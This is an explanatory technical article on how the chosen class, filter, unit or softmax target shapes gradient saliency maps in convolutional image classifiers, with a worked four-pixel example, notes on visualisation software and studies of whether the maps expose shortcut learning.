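# How the choice of class, filter or unit shapes gradient saliency maps in convolutional networks

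## How a saliency map is computed from one chosen number

A gradient saliency map is an image, the same size as the input, that shows how strongly each pixel affects one number inside a neural network. Researchers draw such maps mainly for convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters over them, to find out which part of a photograph a result depends on. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed the version most people meet first, in which the number is the network's score for a class such as "dog". The same calculation works for any of the hundreds of thousands, often millions, of intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to a label, because a gradient can measure how each one depends on the pixels.

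The chosen number is called the target, and it determines what the saliency map shows. Software often takes this choice as a single integer argument, whose meaning depends on the type of layer it refers to.

### Layers and the shapes of their outputs

A grey image is a grid of numbers, from 0 for black to 255 for white in the usual 8-bit format. A colour image stacks three such grids, for red, green and blue, so its size is height × width × channels (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). *MatConvNet* (Vedaldi and Lenc, 2014), the manual of a toolbox for building convolutional networks, describes the output of every layer by the same kind of shape.

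A convolutional layer holds a bank of filters. Each filter is a small array of weights that covers a patch a few pixels high and wide and runs through all the channels, so a "3 × 3" filter on a colour image really has 27 weights. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and writes down one number. That number is a unit. The grid of units that one filter produces is its feature map. All units in a feature map share the same weights and differ only in the region of the image they depend on, their receptive field. Sixteen filters produce sixteen feature maps, and the output of the layer therefore has the shape height × width × filters. Vedaldi and Lenc give its height as

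H″ = 1 + ⌊(H − H′ + P) / S⌋

where H is the height of the input, H′ that of the filter, P the number of rows of zeros added at the top and bottom, and S the step between neighbouring positions (the stride). The brackets mean rounding down, and the width follows the same formula.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) usually follows a convolution and replaces every negative number with zero, without changing the array's shape. Pooling layers reduce the height and width of each feature map but keep the number of feature maps the same. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map, while average pooling keeps the mean.

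In a dense (or fully connected) layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the outputs form a list with no spatial positions. Vedaldi and Lenc treat this layer as a convolution whose output is one unit high and one unit wide. The last dense layer of a classifier gives one class score for each label.

The table below follows a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels through a small invented network.

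| Layer | Output shape | Numbers in the output | Indices needed to point at one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | row, column, colour |
| Convolution: 16 filters of 3 × 3, one pixel of padding on each side, stride 1 | 224 × 224 × 16 | 802,816 | row, column, filter |
| ReLU | 224 × 224 × 16 | 802,816 | row, column, filter |
| Max pooling: 2 × 2 windows, stride 2 | 112 × 112 × 16 | 200,704 | row, column, filter |
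| Dense: 10 outputs | 10 | 10 | output |

The last column matters most for what follows. One integer picks a single number from a dense layer, but in a convolutional layer it picks a filter, whose output is a grid of numbers. The user or whoever wrote the software then has to decide how to reduce that grid to one target number.

### The selector and the gradient

Write x for the image and φ(x) for the output of the layer that holds the target. Let p be a constant array of the same shape as φ(x). The inner product ⟨p, φ(x)⟩ multiplies each entry of φ(x) by the matching entry of p and adds up the results, which gives a single number. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, define the saliency map of an image x₀ as the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels:

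S = ∂⟨p, φ(x)⟩ / ∂x, evaluated at x = x₀

The array p is a selector. If it holds a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the inner product is the value of one unit, and the entry of S at a given pixel is the rate at which that value changes with the pixel. The unit is a class score in the last dense layer, or one filter's response at one position in a convolutional layer.

Giving equal weight to every unit in one feature map, and zero weight to all other maps, selects a filter. If the map has N units, weights of 1 make the target the sum of the map, and weights of 1/N make it the mean. The two gradients differ only by a factor of N, so the saliency maps look the same after rescaling for display. Mahendran and Vedaldi use this kind of selector to separate objects from their background. They run the network on each image without resizing it to the standard input size, so the class layer can produce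 a grid of scores for each class, and their selector covers the whole channel that contains the strongest response.

The selector p is needed because a layer with many outputs has no single gradient. It has one derivative for every pair of input and output values. Vedaldi and Lenc calculate that a layer taking a 32 × 32 × 128 input to an output of the same size has about 17 billion derivatives, which would take 68 GB to store. Fixing p leaves one number per input value, so the result for an image is an array of the same shape as the image.

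The gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the target, not how much the pixel contributes to the target's present value. If the target is 5x₁ + x₂ and the image has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 100, the target's whole value comes from the second pixel. But the gradient is (5, 1), so the map is brightest at the first pixel, which is black. The gradient also has a sign, which is positive where raising a pixel value raises the target. For a colour image, the gradient has three signed numbers per pixel, which a display has to combine. In their segmentation experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi keep the largest magnitude of the three, which discards the sign.

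### From the target back to the pixels

A saliency map is computed with backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks. The weights stay fixed, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the chosen number with respect to the input pixels, whereas in training it computes the gradient of an error measure with respect to the weights.

By the chain rule, the saliency map S is the product of p and the derivative matrices of all the layers from the chosen one down to the first. Backpropagation computes this product starting from p. At each layer, it takes an array ŷ with the shape of the layer's output and returns an array x̂ with the shape of the layer's input, without constructing the layer's large derivative matrix. At the chosen layer, ŷ is p. Each layer below uses the x̂ from the layer above as its ŷ, and the first layer's x̂ is S.

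**Convolution.** Suppose a filter (2, 5) slides over three inputs. The outputs are y₁ = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and y₂ = 2x₂ + 5x₃. If the arriving signal is ŷ = (1, 10), each output passes its signal back to the inputs it came from, multiplied by the weight that connects them:

x̂ = (2 × 1, 5 × 1 + 2 × 10, 5 × 10) = (2, 25, 50)

The filter covers the middle input at both positions, so that input's two shares are added. Sliding the flipped filter (5, 2) over the zero-padded signal (0, 1, 10, 0) gives the same three numbers, which is why Simonyan and colleagues write this step as a convolution with the flipped filter. Mahendran and Vedaldi write it as multiplication by the transposed weight matrix, and the same rule applies to a dense layer. The rule does not use the bias or the input values.

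A ReLU passes the signal back unchanged wherever its input was positive during the forward pass, and sets it to zero elsewhere. With inputs (4, −1) and an arriving signal (−3, 7), the result is (−3, 0). The −3 gets through because the sign of the signal doesn't matter. At an input of exactly zero, the derivative does not exist and is usually set to zero. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, two related methods, differ from the plain gradient mainly in this rule.

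**Max pooling** sends the whole signal back to the input that had the largest value in the window, and the other inputs get zero. If a window holds (6, 9) and the arriving signal is 4, the inputs receive (0, 4). Average pooling would split the signal evenly and give (2, 2). If windows overlap and the same input is the largest in two of them, it receives the sum of both signals.

In a network built only from these layers, the image therefore affects the backward pass only through which ReLU inputs were positive and which value was largest in each pooling window. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this the bottleneck information. If such a network has no biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the target but leaves the map unchanged. Some older networks, such as AlexNet (2012), also rescale each value according to the values in neighbouring channels, and the derivative of that step depends on the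 values themselves.

The backward pass is also linear in p, so the map for the sum of two targets in a layer is the sum of their maps. The map for a filter's summed response is therefore the sum of the maps for all its units. Mapping a second target on the same image requires only a new p and another backward pass, since the forward values do not change.

### Three pictures that are easy to mistake for a saliency map

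A picture of a filter's weights shows what the filter learned in training and does not depend on an input image. This works well in the first layer, where the weights multiply pixels directly. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) note that first-layer filters often look like stroke detectors after training on handwritten digits and like edge detectors after training on patches of natural images. From the second layer on, the weights multiply the outputs of earlier filters. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 feature maps has 576 weights, none of which applies directly to a pixel or colour. *What is Activation Maximization?*, a page in the documentation for the visualisation package keras-vis, gives this as the reason deeper filters are hard to interpret.

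A picture of activations displays a feature map from the forward pass, with one number per position, and shows where in the image the filter responds. The map is often coarser than the image (112 × 112 against 224 × 224 after the pooling layer in the table above), and it still shows activations, not gradients, when stretched to fit over the photograph. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presents two separate tools, one that shows live activations as a webcam image changes and one that produces images by optimisation.

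That second approach is activation maximisation, and it is the closest relative of the three because it uses the same gradient. Erhan and colleagues hold the trained weights θ fixed and look for the input that makes a chosen unit h as active as possible among all inputs of a given size ρ:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Activation maximisation starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to those pixels, moves the pixels a step in that direction, rescales the image to the average norm of the dataset, and repeats until the activation hardly rises any more. It then displays the final image. A saliency map instead displays the gradient computed at a photograph, which is left unchanged. If the ascent began from a photograph, its first step would be a multiple of that photograph's signed saliency map.

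In keras-vis, the argument `filter_indices` specifies an output when the layer is dense and a filter when it is convolutional, both for gradient saliency maps and for activation maximisation.

x* may not characterise a unit well, because the search for it can give different results from different starting points. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting points and mostly reached the same pattern on digits of 28 × 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 × 12. With patches of 20 × 20, the search no longer settled on a single answer. Their networks were deep belief nets and stacked autoencoders, so the agreement between starting points is weak evidence about convolutional networks on full photographs.

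Some of the confusion is understandable, because three of these pictures coincide in the first layer and differ only in deeper layers. A first-layer unit before the ReLU is a linear function of the pixels, so its saliency map is the filter's weights placed at the unit's position, with zeros around them. The input that maximises the unit is proportional to the same weights.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

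The following sections use the same example. The image is a single row of four grey pixels, x = (3, 1, 0, 2). A convolutional layer with stride 1, no padding and no biases applies two filters of width 2, A = (1, −1) and B = (−1, 1). Each filter fits at 1 + (4 − 2)/1 = 3 positions, so the output has shape 1 × 3 × 2.

Filter A subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, giving 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 0 = 1 and 0 − 2 = −2. Its output is positive where brightness falls from left to right. Filter B is the negative of filter A, so its output is positive where brightness rises. Both outputs pass through a ReLU, and a pooling step then sums each feature map.

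| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A before ReLU | 2 | 1 | −2 | |
| Filter A after ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0 | a = 3 |
| Filter B before ReLU | −2 | −1 | 2 | |
| Filter B after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 | b = 2 |

A dense layer with two outputs turns the sums into class scores:

z₁ = 2a − b = 2 × 3 − 2 = 4

z₂ = b − a = 2 − 3 = −1

Class 1 has the higher score, so the network labels this image as class 1.

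The choice of p determines whether the target is a unit, a filter or a class. For a unit or a filter, p weights the six values after the ReLU. A p with a 1 at filter A, position 2, and zeros elsewhere selects a single unit, whose value is 1. A p with ones at all three positions of filter A and zeros for filter B selects filter A's summed response, a = 3. For a class, p weights the two outputs of the dense layer, and p = (1, 0) selects the class score z₁ = 4.

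## Choosing an output in the final dense layer

In the last dense layer of a classifier, the training labels determine which class each output represents. If the label file lists "dog" as class 5, training raises output 5 on photographs of dogs, so index 5 then selects the dog score. Simonyan and colleagues point out that a network trained without labels has no such assignment. Le and colleagues, who had trained a deep autoencoder without labels, needed a separate set of annotated images to find the unit that responded to a particular class. The hidden units of a supervised classifier also have no assigned classes, because the labels apply only to its outputs.

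### From a linear model to a class map

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S_c(I) = w_cᵀI + b_c

Here I is the image written out as one long list of pixel values, w_c holds one weight per pixel for class c, and b_c is a constant. The magnitude of a weight then gives the importance of its pixel for the class. A convolutional network has no such fixed weights, because its score is a highly non-linear function of the image. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a linear function approximates the score well. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

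S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀

The weights w now depend on the image as well as the class. Simonyan and colleagues expect the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object. The mathematics does not guarantee this, and much later research on saliency maps tests it.

One backward pass gives the derivatives w. For a grey image, the map shows the magnitude of each derivative. For a colour image, it shows the largest magnitude among each pixel's three channels, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 become 0.7. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over 10 cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, and they averaged the 10 corresponding maps too. Their published maps are therefore probably smoother than a map from a single backward pass.

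In the four-pixel example, p = (1, 0) selects z₁ = 2a − b. The dense layer sends back a signal of 2 to filter A's sum and −1 to filter B's sum, and the summing step copies each signal to all three positions. The ReLUs block position 3 of filter A and positions 1 and 2 of filter B, which leaves (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, −1). Passing these back through the filters gives (2, 0, −2, 0) from A and (0, 0, 1, −1) from B. The map is their sum:

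∂z₁/∂x = (2, 0, −1, −1)

Displayed as magnitudes, the gradient is (2, 0, 1, 1). If pixel 4 brightens by 0.5, the score falls from 4 to 3.5, which matches the pixel's derivative of −1. Pixel 2 has a derivative of 0 even though two active units depend on it, because brightening it lowers one unit by as much as it raises the other.

The approximation holds only until a ReLU switches on or off. Raising pixel 2 from 1 to 4 makes it brighter than pixel 1, which switches filter A off and filter B on at position 1. The score rises to 5 as a result, even though the gradient for pixel 2 was zero before the change.

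### The localisation test of 2013

To test whether the bright pixels lie on the object, Simonyan and colleagues entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013). Entrants had up to five guesses to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it.

Simonyan and colleagues used the saliency map to collect colour samples, because thresholding the map alone may capture only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. They took pixels above the 95% quantile of the map (the brightest 5%) as a sample of the object, and pixels below the 30% quantile as a sample of the background. They fitted a colour model to each sample and passed both models to GraphCut, an algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background using colour and the continuity between neighbouring pixels. They then drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground.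 They did this for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

Simonyan and colleagues reached a top-5 error of 46.4% using only image labels, which was better than the 50.0% of their fully supervised entry the year before. The winning entry, *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), reached 29.9% with a network trained to predict object boundaries.

The 46.4% figure reflects the combined performance of the classifier, the map and GraphCut. The network left the correct label out of its top five on 17.7% of validation images, and those count as errors wherever the box is placed. Simonyan and colleagues give no result for the same procedure with a substitute for the map, such as a central patch, so readers can't tell from their figures how much the map itself added.

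The result is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers who wanted locations from image labels turned from pixel gradients to the feature maps of late convolutional layers. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) traces this shift through class activation mapping to Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps by gradients of the class score. Pixel gradients are still used for quick checks. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) considers gradient and activation maps useful for rapid inspection and debugging because they need only a few backward passes.

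### How software picks the class

*What is Saliency?*, a page in the keras-vis documentation, explains that the user sets `layer_idx` to the final dense layer and `filter_indices` to the wanted class. For a multi-label classifier, which can assign both "dog" and "sofa" to one photograph, `filter_indices` can hold several indices. Summing the class scores into one target also sums their derivatives, so a pixel with a derivative of 3 for "dog" and −3 for "sofa" has a value of zero in the combined map. Computing a separate map for each class avoids this cancellation.

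A list of indices can mean different things in different packages. According to *Scores*, a documentation page for tf-keras-vis, a similar package, `CategoricalScore([20, 48, 128])` picks one class for each of three images, and the list must contain one index per image. It does not combine three classes on a single image.

Some binary classifiers have a single output between 0 and 1. To make a saliency map for "no", tf-keras-vis multiplies that output by −1, which reverses every sign in the gradient. The maps for "yes" and "no" therefore look identical if the display shows only magnitudes.

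Other software chooses the class if the user gives no index. The gradient code of MONAI, a medical imaging toolkit, takes the highest-scoring class. Researchers often do the same. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, defines its target as the score of the predicted class. This choice suits the question of why the network gave its answer. But if the network labels a photograph of a dog "wolf", the default map is computed from the "wolf" score, and a user interested in the "dog" score has to supply the index for "dog". The default can also change the target without the user noticing. If a small edit to an image changes the predicted label, the maps before and after the edit are computed from different classes' scores.

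The choice of output also matters when testing saliency maps. A common test alters the pixels that a map marks as important and records how much the network's confidence drops. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the choice between the predicted and the true class among the design decisions that affect the results of such tests.

### Regression outputs and the sign of the gradient

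A regression network predicts a quantity instead of a class. If its only output is a car's steering angle, there is no output index to choose, but the sign of the gradient becomes important. Suppose z₁ in the example were an angle of 4 degrees, with positive angles to the right. The map (2, 0, −1, −1) would mean that brightening pixel 1 steers the car further right, while brightening pixel 3 or pixel 4 steers it back to the left. A map showing only magnitudes would not distinguish these opposite effects.

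The gradient's sign shows how brightening a pixel affects the output, but the object at that pixel may have the opposite effect. For example, a shadow darkens the road's pixels, so if their gradients are positive, the shadow shifts the steering to the left.

By default, the keras-vis map shows how to increase the output. To show how to decrease it, *What is Saliency?* recommends the option `grad_modifier='negate'`, which flips the signs of the same gradient. To show pixels that "maintain" the output, it recommends abs(1/gradient), which makes small gradients large.

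This third display does not match its description. Taking the reciprocal of each magnitude only reverses the order of the pixels, so the result is the ordinary magnitude map with bright and dark exchanged. In the example it gives (0.5, ∞, 1, 1), which makes pixel 2 the brightest. But z₁ stays at 4 for every value of pixel 2 from 0 to 3, so that pixel is not what keeps the output at 4. In a photograph, an irrelevant patch of sky would appear bright for the same reason.

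A pixel that matters a great deal can also have a near-zero gradient. For example, the output t = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is saturated, so its gradient is 0, although x alone determines its value. This pixel looks the same as the patch of sky in the reciprocal display.

tf-keras-vis handles "maintain" differently. It uses the target |1/(v − y)|, where y is the network's output and v the value to maintain, so the target grows as the output approaches v. By the chain rule, its gradient is

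± 1/(v − y)² × ∂y/∂x

The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so after rescaling for display, the "maintain" map is identical to the map for an increase if the output is below v, or the map for a decrease if it is above. To find out what keeps a steering angle steady, a user has to make larger changes to the image, such as covering a lane marking, and rerun the network to see how far the angle moves.

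### Sensitivity is not contribution

*What is Saliency?* describes the highlighted regions as those that "most contribute towards the output", but a gradient measures sensitivity. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the usual measure of contribution for a linear model, which is the weight multiplied by the pixel's value. For z₁ in the example the two measures differ:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
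|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of z₁ | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient × value | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The products add up to exactly 4, the value of z₁, because this network has no biases. Pixels 3 and 4 have the same gradient, but pixel 3 contributes nothing because it is black, while pixel 4 lowers the score by 2.

Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is 0, multiplying the gradient by the pixel value can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper without necessarily revealing anything about the network.

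The black ball is a problem because the product silently treats 0 as the value of an absent pixel. Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, makes this baseline explicit. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* gives its formula for an image x and a baseline u:

φ(x; u) = (x − u) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(u + α(x − u)) dα

The integral averages the gradient of the score f along a straight line from the baseline to the image, and ⊙ multiplies that average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the image and the baseline. For the saturated output t at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the difference, 2, gives 1, the full value of the output. The plain gradient and its product with x are both 0. The result still depends on the baseline, and with u = 1.5 the pixel's attribution would be 0.

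The gradient shows which small changes to the pixels would change a score. To divide the score among the pixels, a user needs a measure of contribution and has to choose a baseline to compare the pixels with.

### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps of real photographs are usually speckled, with bright points scattered well beyond the object. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle could be accurate, since the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, but they suspect it appears because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with changes to the image too small to see. They moved one photograph along a short line in pixel space to a version that looks the same to a person. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives at the one pixel they tracked changed considerably. One pixel is weak evidence for a general claim, but the structure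 of ReLU networks makes the claim plausible.

In the four-pixel network, for example, raising pixel 2 from 2.9 to 3.1 only increases the score from 4 to 4.1, but the gradient jumps from (2, 0, −1, −1) to (1, 1, −1, −1) because two ReLUs switch. A photograph passes through thousands of ReLUs, and many of them may be close to switching.

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues propose, adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages their maps:

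M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

With pixel 2 at exactly 3 and very little noise, about half the copies fall on each side of the jump, and the average is close to (1.5, 0.5, −1, −1). For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They judged coherence by eye because there was no ground truth, and a map that looks cleaner may not be more accurate.

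By default, MONAI departs from the published formula by squaring each gradient before adding, then dividing the square root of the total by the number of copies, so opposite signs no longer cancel. For two copies with derivatives of 5 and −5, the published formula gives 0, but MONAI returns about 3.5. If the user gives no class index, MONAI picks the highest-scoring class separately for each noisy copy. The map then mixes gradients of different classes whenever noise changes the predicted label. Passing the index prevents this by keeping the class the same for every copy.

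Display settings also affect how the map looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Without the cap, the map may be almost entirely black. They got clearer pictures from gradient magnitudes on ImageNet photographs, where an object can be darker or lighter than its surroundings. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the positive gradients are informative on their own.

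### Can a class map expose reliance on the background?

*What is Saliency?* opens with a case in which every training photograph of a bird also shows a leafy tree, so the network may have learned to recognise the tree. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation. To test saliency maps, they plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the maps highlight it.

Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles and put a white 5 × 5 marker in the top left corner of every automobile image in the training set. The network was right on 98.0% of test images with the marker and 63.0% without it, so it relied on the marker. On marked images, the brightest pixel of the saliency map fell inside the corner square in 96% of cases, compared with 0% on the same images for a network trained without markers. This is the result one would hope for, but it comes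 from one small network and a conspicuous marker whose position the tester knew.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a broader test and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. A network counted as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10%. They then compared maps with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For the plain gradient and the tag, the scores were:

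| Maps compared | Bone age (hand) | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Tag-reliant against normal network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Saliency maps resemble the tag both in networks that rely on it and in networks that ignore it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's maps matched the ideal map more closely than the tag-reliant network's did. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. SmoothGrad scored 0.66, 0.49 and 0.76 on the comparison in the top row, so smoothing hardly helped. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

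Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps of a network with a shortcut gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Those who saw only predictions gave a median of 4. The maps may have made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the faulty network.

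To confirm a suspected shortcut, they recommend computing the saliency map on an image that contains the suspected signal, for the class associated with that signal. For example, if a hospital tag appears mainly on X-rays of young children, this means computing the map for the young children score, even if the network predicts another age group for that image. Defaulting to the predicted class can miss the shortcut.

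Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the way Adebayo and colleagues measured success. In their tests with simple shapes, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on similarity to the ideal map, where a perfect heatmap scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between larger random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the pictures. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, and a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square and 72% when it was added noise, against 50% for guessing. The heatmaps evidently contain information about shortcuts, much of which people cannot see. Extracting that information requires a large collection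 of networks already sorted into good and bad, which someone checking a single network does not have.

More recent work suggests that features of the image itself can cause false positives in saliency maps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to separate cats from dogs using images with a faint watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. In all three conditions, a watermark in the test image roughly doubled the importance of the area it covered. Whether the watermark had been more common in one class or equally common in both during training explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without watermarks.

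The study supports only limited conclusions about class gradients, because its five main methods do not include the plain gradient, and several of them, such as Integrated Gradients, multiply by pixel values and so favour bright areas. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, some of these methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more. DeconvNet still highlighted the watermark without multiplying by pixel values, which suggests that gradient-like maps also highlight sharp edges.

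A network can also be sensitive to a feature without using it as a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks classified slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks did affect their scores. A map that highlights a watermark may accurately show this sensitivity and still mislead someone who takes it as proof of a shortcut.

The opposite error, failing to reveal a shortcut the network has learned, occurs when the shortcut is missing from the test image. On images without the marker, the peak of Birchfield's saliency maps fell in the corner in only 56% of cases, compared with about 2% expected by chance. One likely reason is that a unit that detects the marker is inactive when the marker is absent, so its ReLU blocks the gradient. Grad-CAM did better in Birchfield's test, at 92%, but *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a case where it failed.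 A network had learned to associate a patch with sheep, and often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM on a misclassified sheep did not reveal the cause, which was visible only in the training images.

Because single maps are unreliable, several groups now pool them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks across a dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the importance of meaningful regions and reports finding shortcuts that barely affected accuracy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested another pooling method, SpRAy, which clusters many attribution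 maps to find recurring strategies. It struggled when the shortcut was a complex feature or when very few training images lacked the shortcut.

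## Class score, softmax probability or difference between classes

Setting the index to "dog" still leaves several numbers that could serve as the target. The softmax function turns the class scores S_c from the last dense layer into class probabilities:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

A user can compute the gradient of a class's score, its softmax probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the difference between two classes' scores. These targets can give different maps for the same photograph and class.

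The class score and the prediction are easy to mix up. Birchfield, for example, defines a saliency map by the gradient of the class score, then describes a bright pixel as one where a small change would most affect the prediction. But the prediction depends on how the scores compare with one another. A pixel that raises every class's score by the same amount has a large score gradient but no effect on the prediction.

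### The gradient of a probability

Raising the score of class c raises its own probability, and raising any other score lowers it:

∂p_c/∂S_c = p_c(1 − p_c)

∂p_c/∂S_k = −p_c p_k, for every other class k

To get from the scores to the pixels, the chain rule multiplies each of these derivatives by the gradient of the corresponding score and adds up the results. Collecting the terms gives

∇p_c = p_c(∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k)

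where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sum runs over all classes, including c, so it is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. *ECSEL* (2026), which builds classifiers from equations instead of convolutions, derives the same formula for proportional changes in a feature. A feature raises a class's probability only if its gradient for that class exceeds this average.

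Taking the logarithm removes the factor in front:

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k

In the four-pixel example, the scores z₁ = 4 and z₂ = −1 give p₁ = 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.9933 and p₂ ≈ 0.0067. The gradient of z₂ is (−1, 0, 0, 1), and the possible targets for class 1 compare as follows:

| Target | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Which pixels change the score for class 1? |
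| p₁ | 0.020 | 0 | −0.0066 | −0.0133 | Which pixels change the probability of class 1? |
| log p₁ | 0.020 | 0 | −0.0067 | −0.0134 | Which pixels change the training loss for class 1? |
| z₁ − z₂ | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Which pixels favour class 1 over class 2? |

Softmax shrinks every value in the map, about a hundredfold for pixel 1, but rescaling the map for display hides this. Softmax also changes the relative sizes of the values, which remains visible after rescaling. Brightening pixel 3 or pixel 4 lowers z₁ at the same rate, but pixel 4 has twice as much effect on p₁ because brightening it also raises z₂.

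With only two classes, the last three rows are multiples of one another, so their maps look identical after rescaling. They can differ when there is a third class. Suppose the dense layer had another output, z₃ = a = 3. The gradient of z₁ would stay the same, but p₁ would fall to 0.73 and its gradient would become proportional to (1.04, 0, −0.02, −1.02). Pixel 3 almost disappears from the probability map because brightening it lowers the scores of class 1 and the class with the next-highest score equally. Unlike a score map, a probability map therefore depends on the network's other classes.

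On a single image, the maps for p_c and log p_c always look the same after rescaling. They can differ when a method combines gradients from several images, because p_c varies from image to image. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied SmoothGrad to log p_c, averaging over 100 noisy copies. With p_c as the target, copies on which the network gave the class a low probability would have counted for less. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give a matching example. Switching between the two targets barely changed the Grad-CAM map but changed the RSI Grad-CAM map, which combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the photograph.

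### Why software removes the softmax

Simonyan and colleagues preferred class scores to softmax probabilities when generating images by activation maximisation, because a search can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image look any more like a dog. They also tried maximising the probability, and the results were less visually distinct. They used the score again for saliency maps, but did not repeat the argument or compare the two targets.

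Software packages have adopted this advice. keras-vis recommends replacing softmax with a linear output when maximising a class output, for the same reason. The tf-keras-vis tutorial warns that softmax may also obstruct saliency maps. *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, a reference page for the same package, recommends the replacement for every visualisation except Score-CAM, which does not use gradients. The `ReplaceToLinear` option removes the softmax from a copy of the network without changing the weights, so the class index selects S_c instead of p_c.

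Without this step, the target depends on the network's last layer. The VGG16 network in the tutorial ends in a softmax, so a class index selects a probability. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that PyTorch classifiers usually end at the class scores, so methods designed to explain probabilities often explain scores instead.

Simonyan and colleagues' argument applies only partly to saliency maps. The gradient of p_c contains terms for the other classes, so a pixel can be bright in a probability map only because it affects another class's score. But activation maximisation can produce an image that looks nothing like the class, whereas a saliency map can be computed for a real photograph. There, pixels that lower the "wolf" score may help a user who asks why the network scored "dog" above "wolf", though a user who asks which pixels count as evidence for "dog" has reason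 to exclude them.

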